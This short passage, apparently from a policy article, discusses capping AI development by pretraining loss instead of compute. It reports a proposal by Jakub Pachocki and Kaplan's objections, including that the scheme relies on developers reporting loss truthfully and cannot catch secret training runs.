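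Limits could be based on pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pause at agreed levels of this loss. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms, but Kaplan sees drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect what a model learns in later training. The limit would also depend on developers measuring the loss and reporting it truthfully. Someone training a model in secret would report nothing, whether the chips were at an undeclared site or in part of a declared one.
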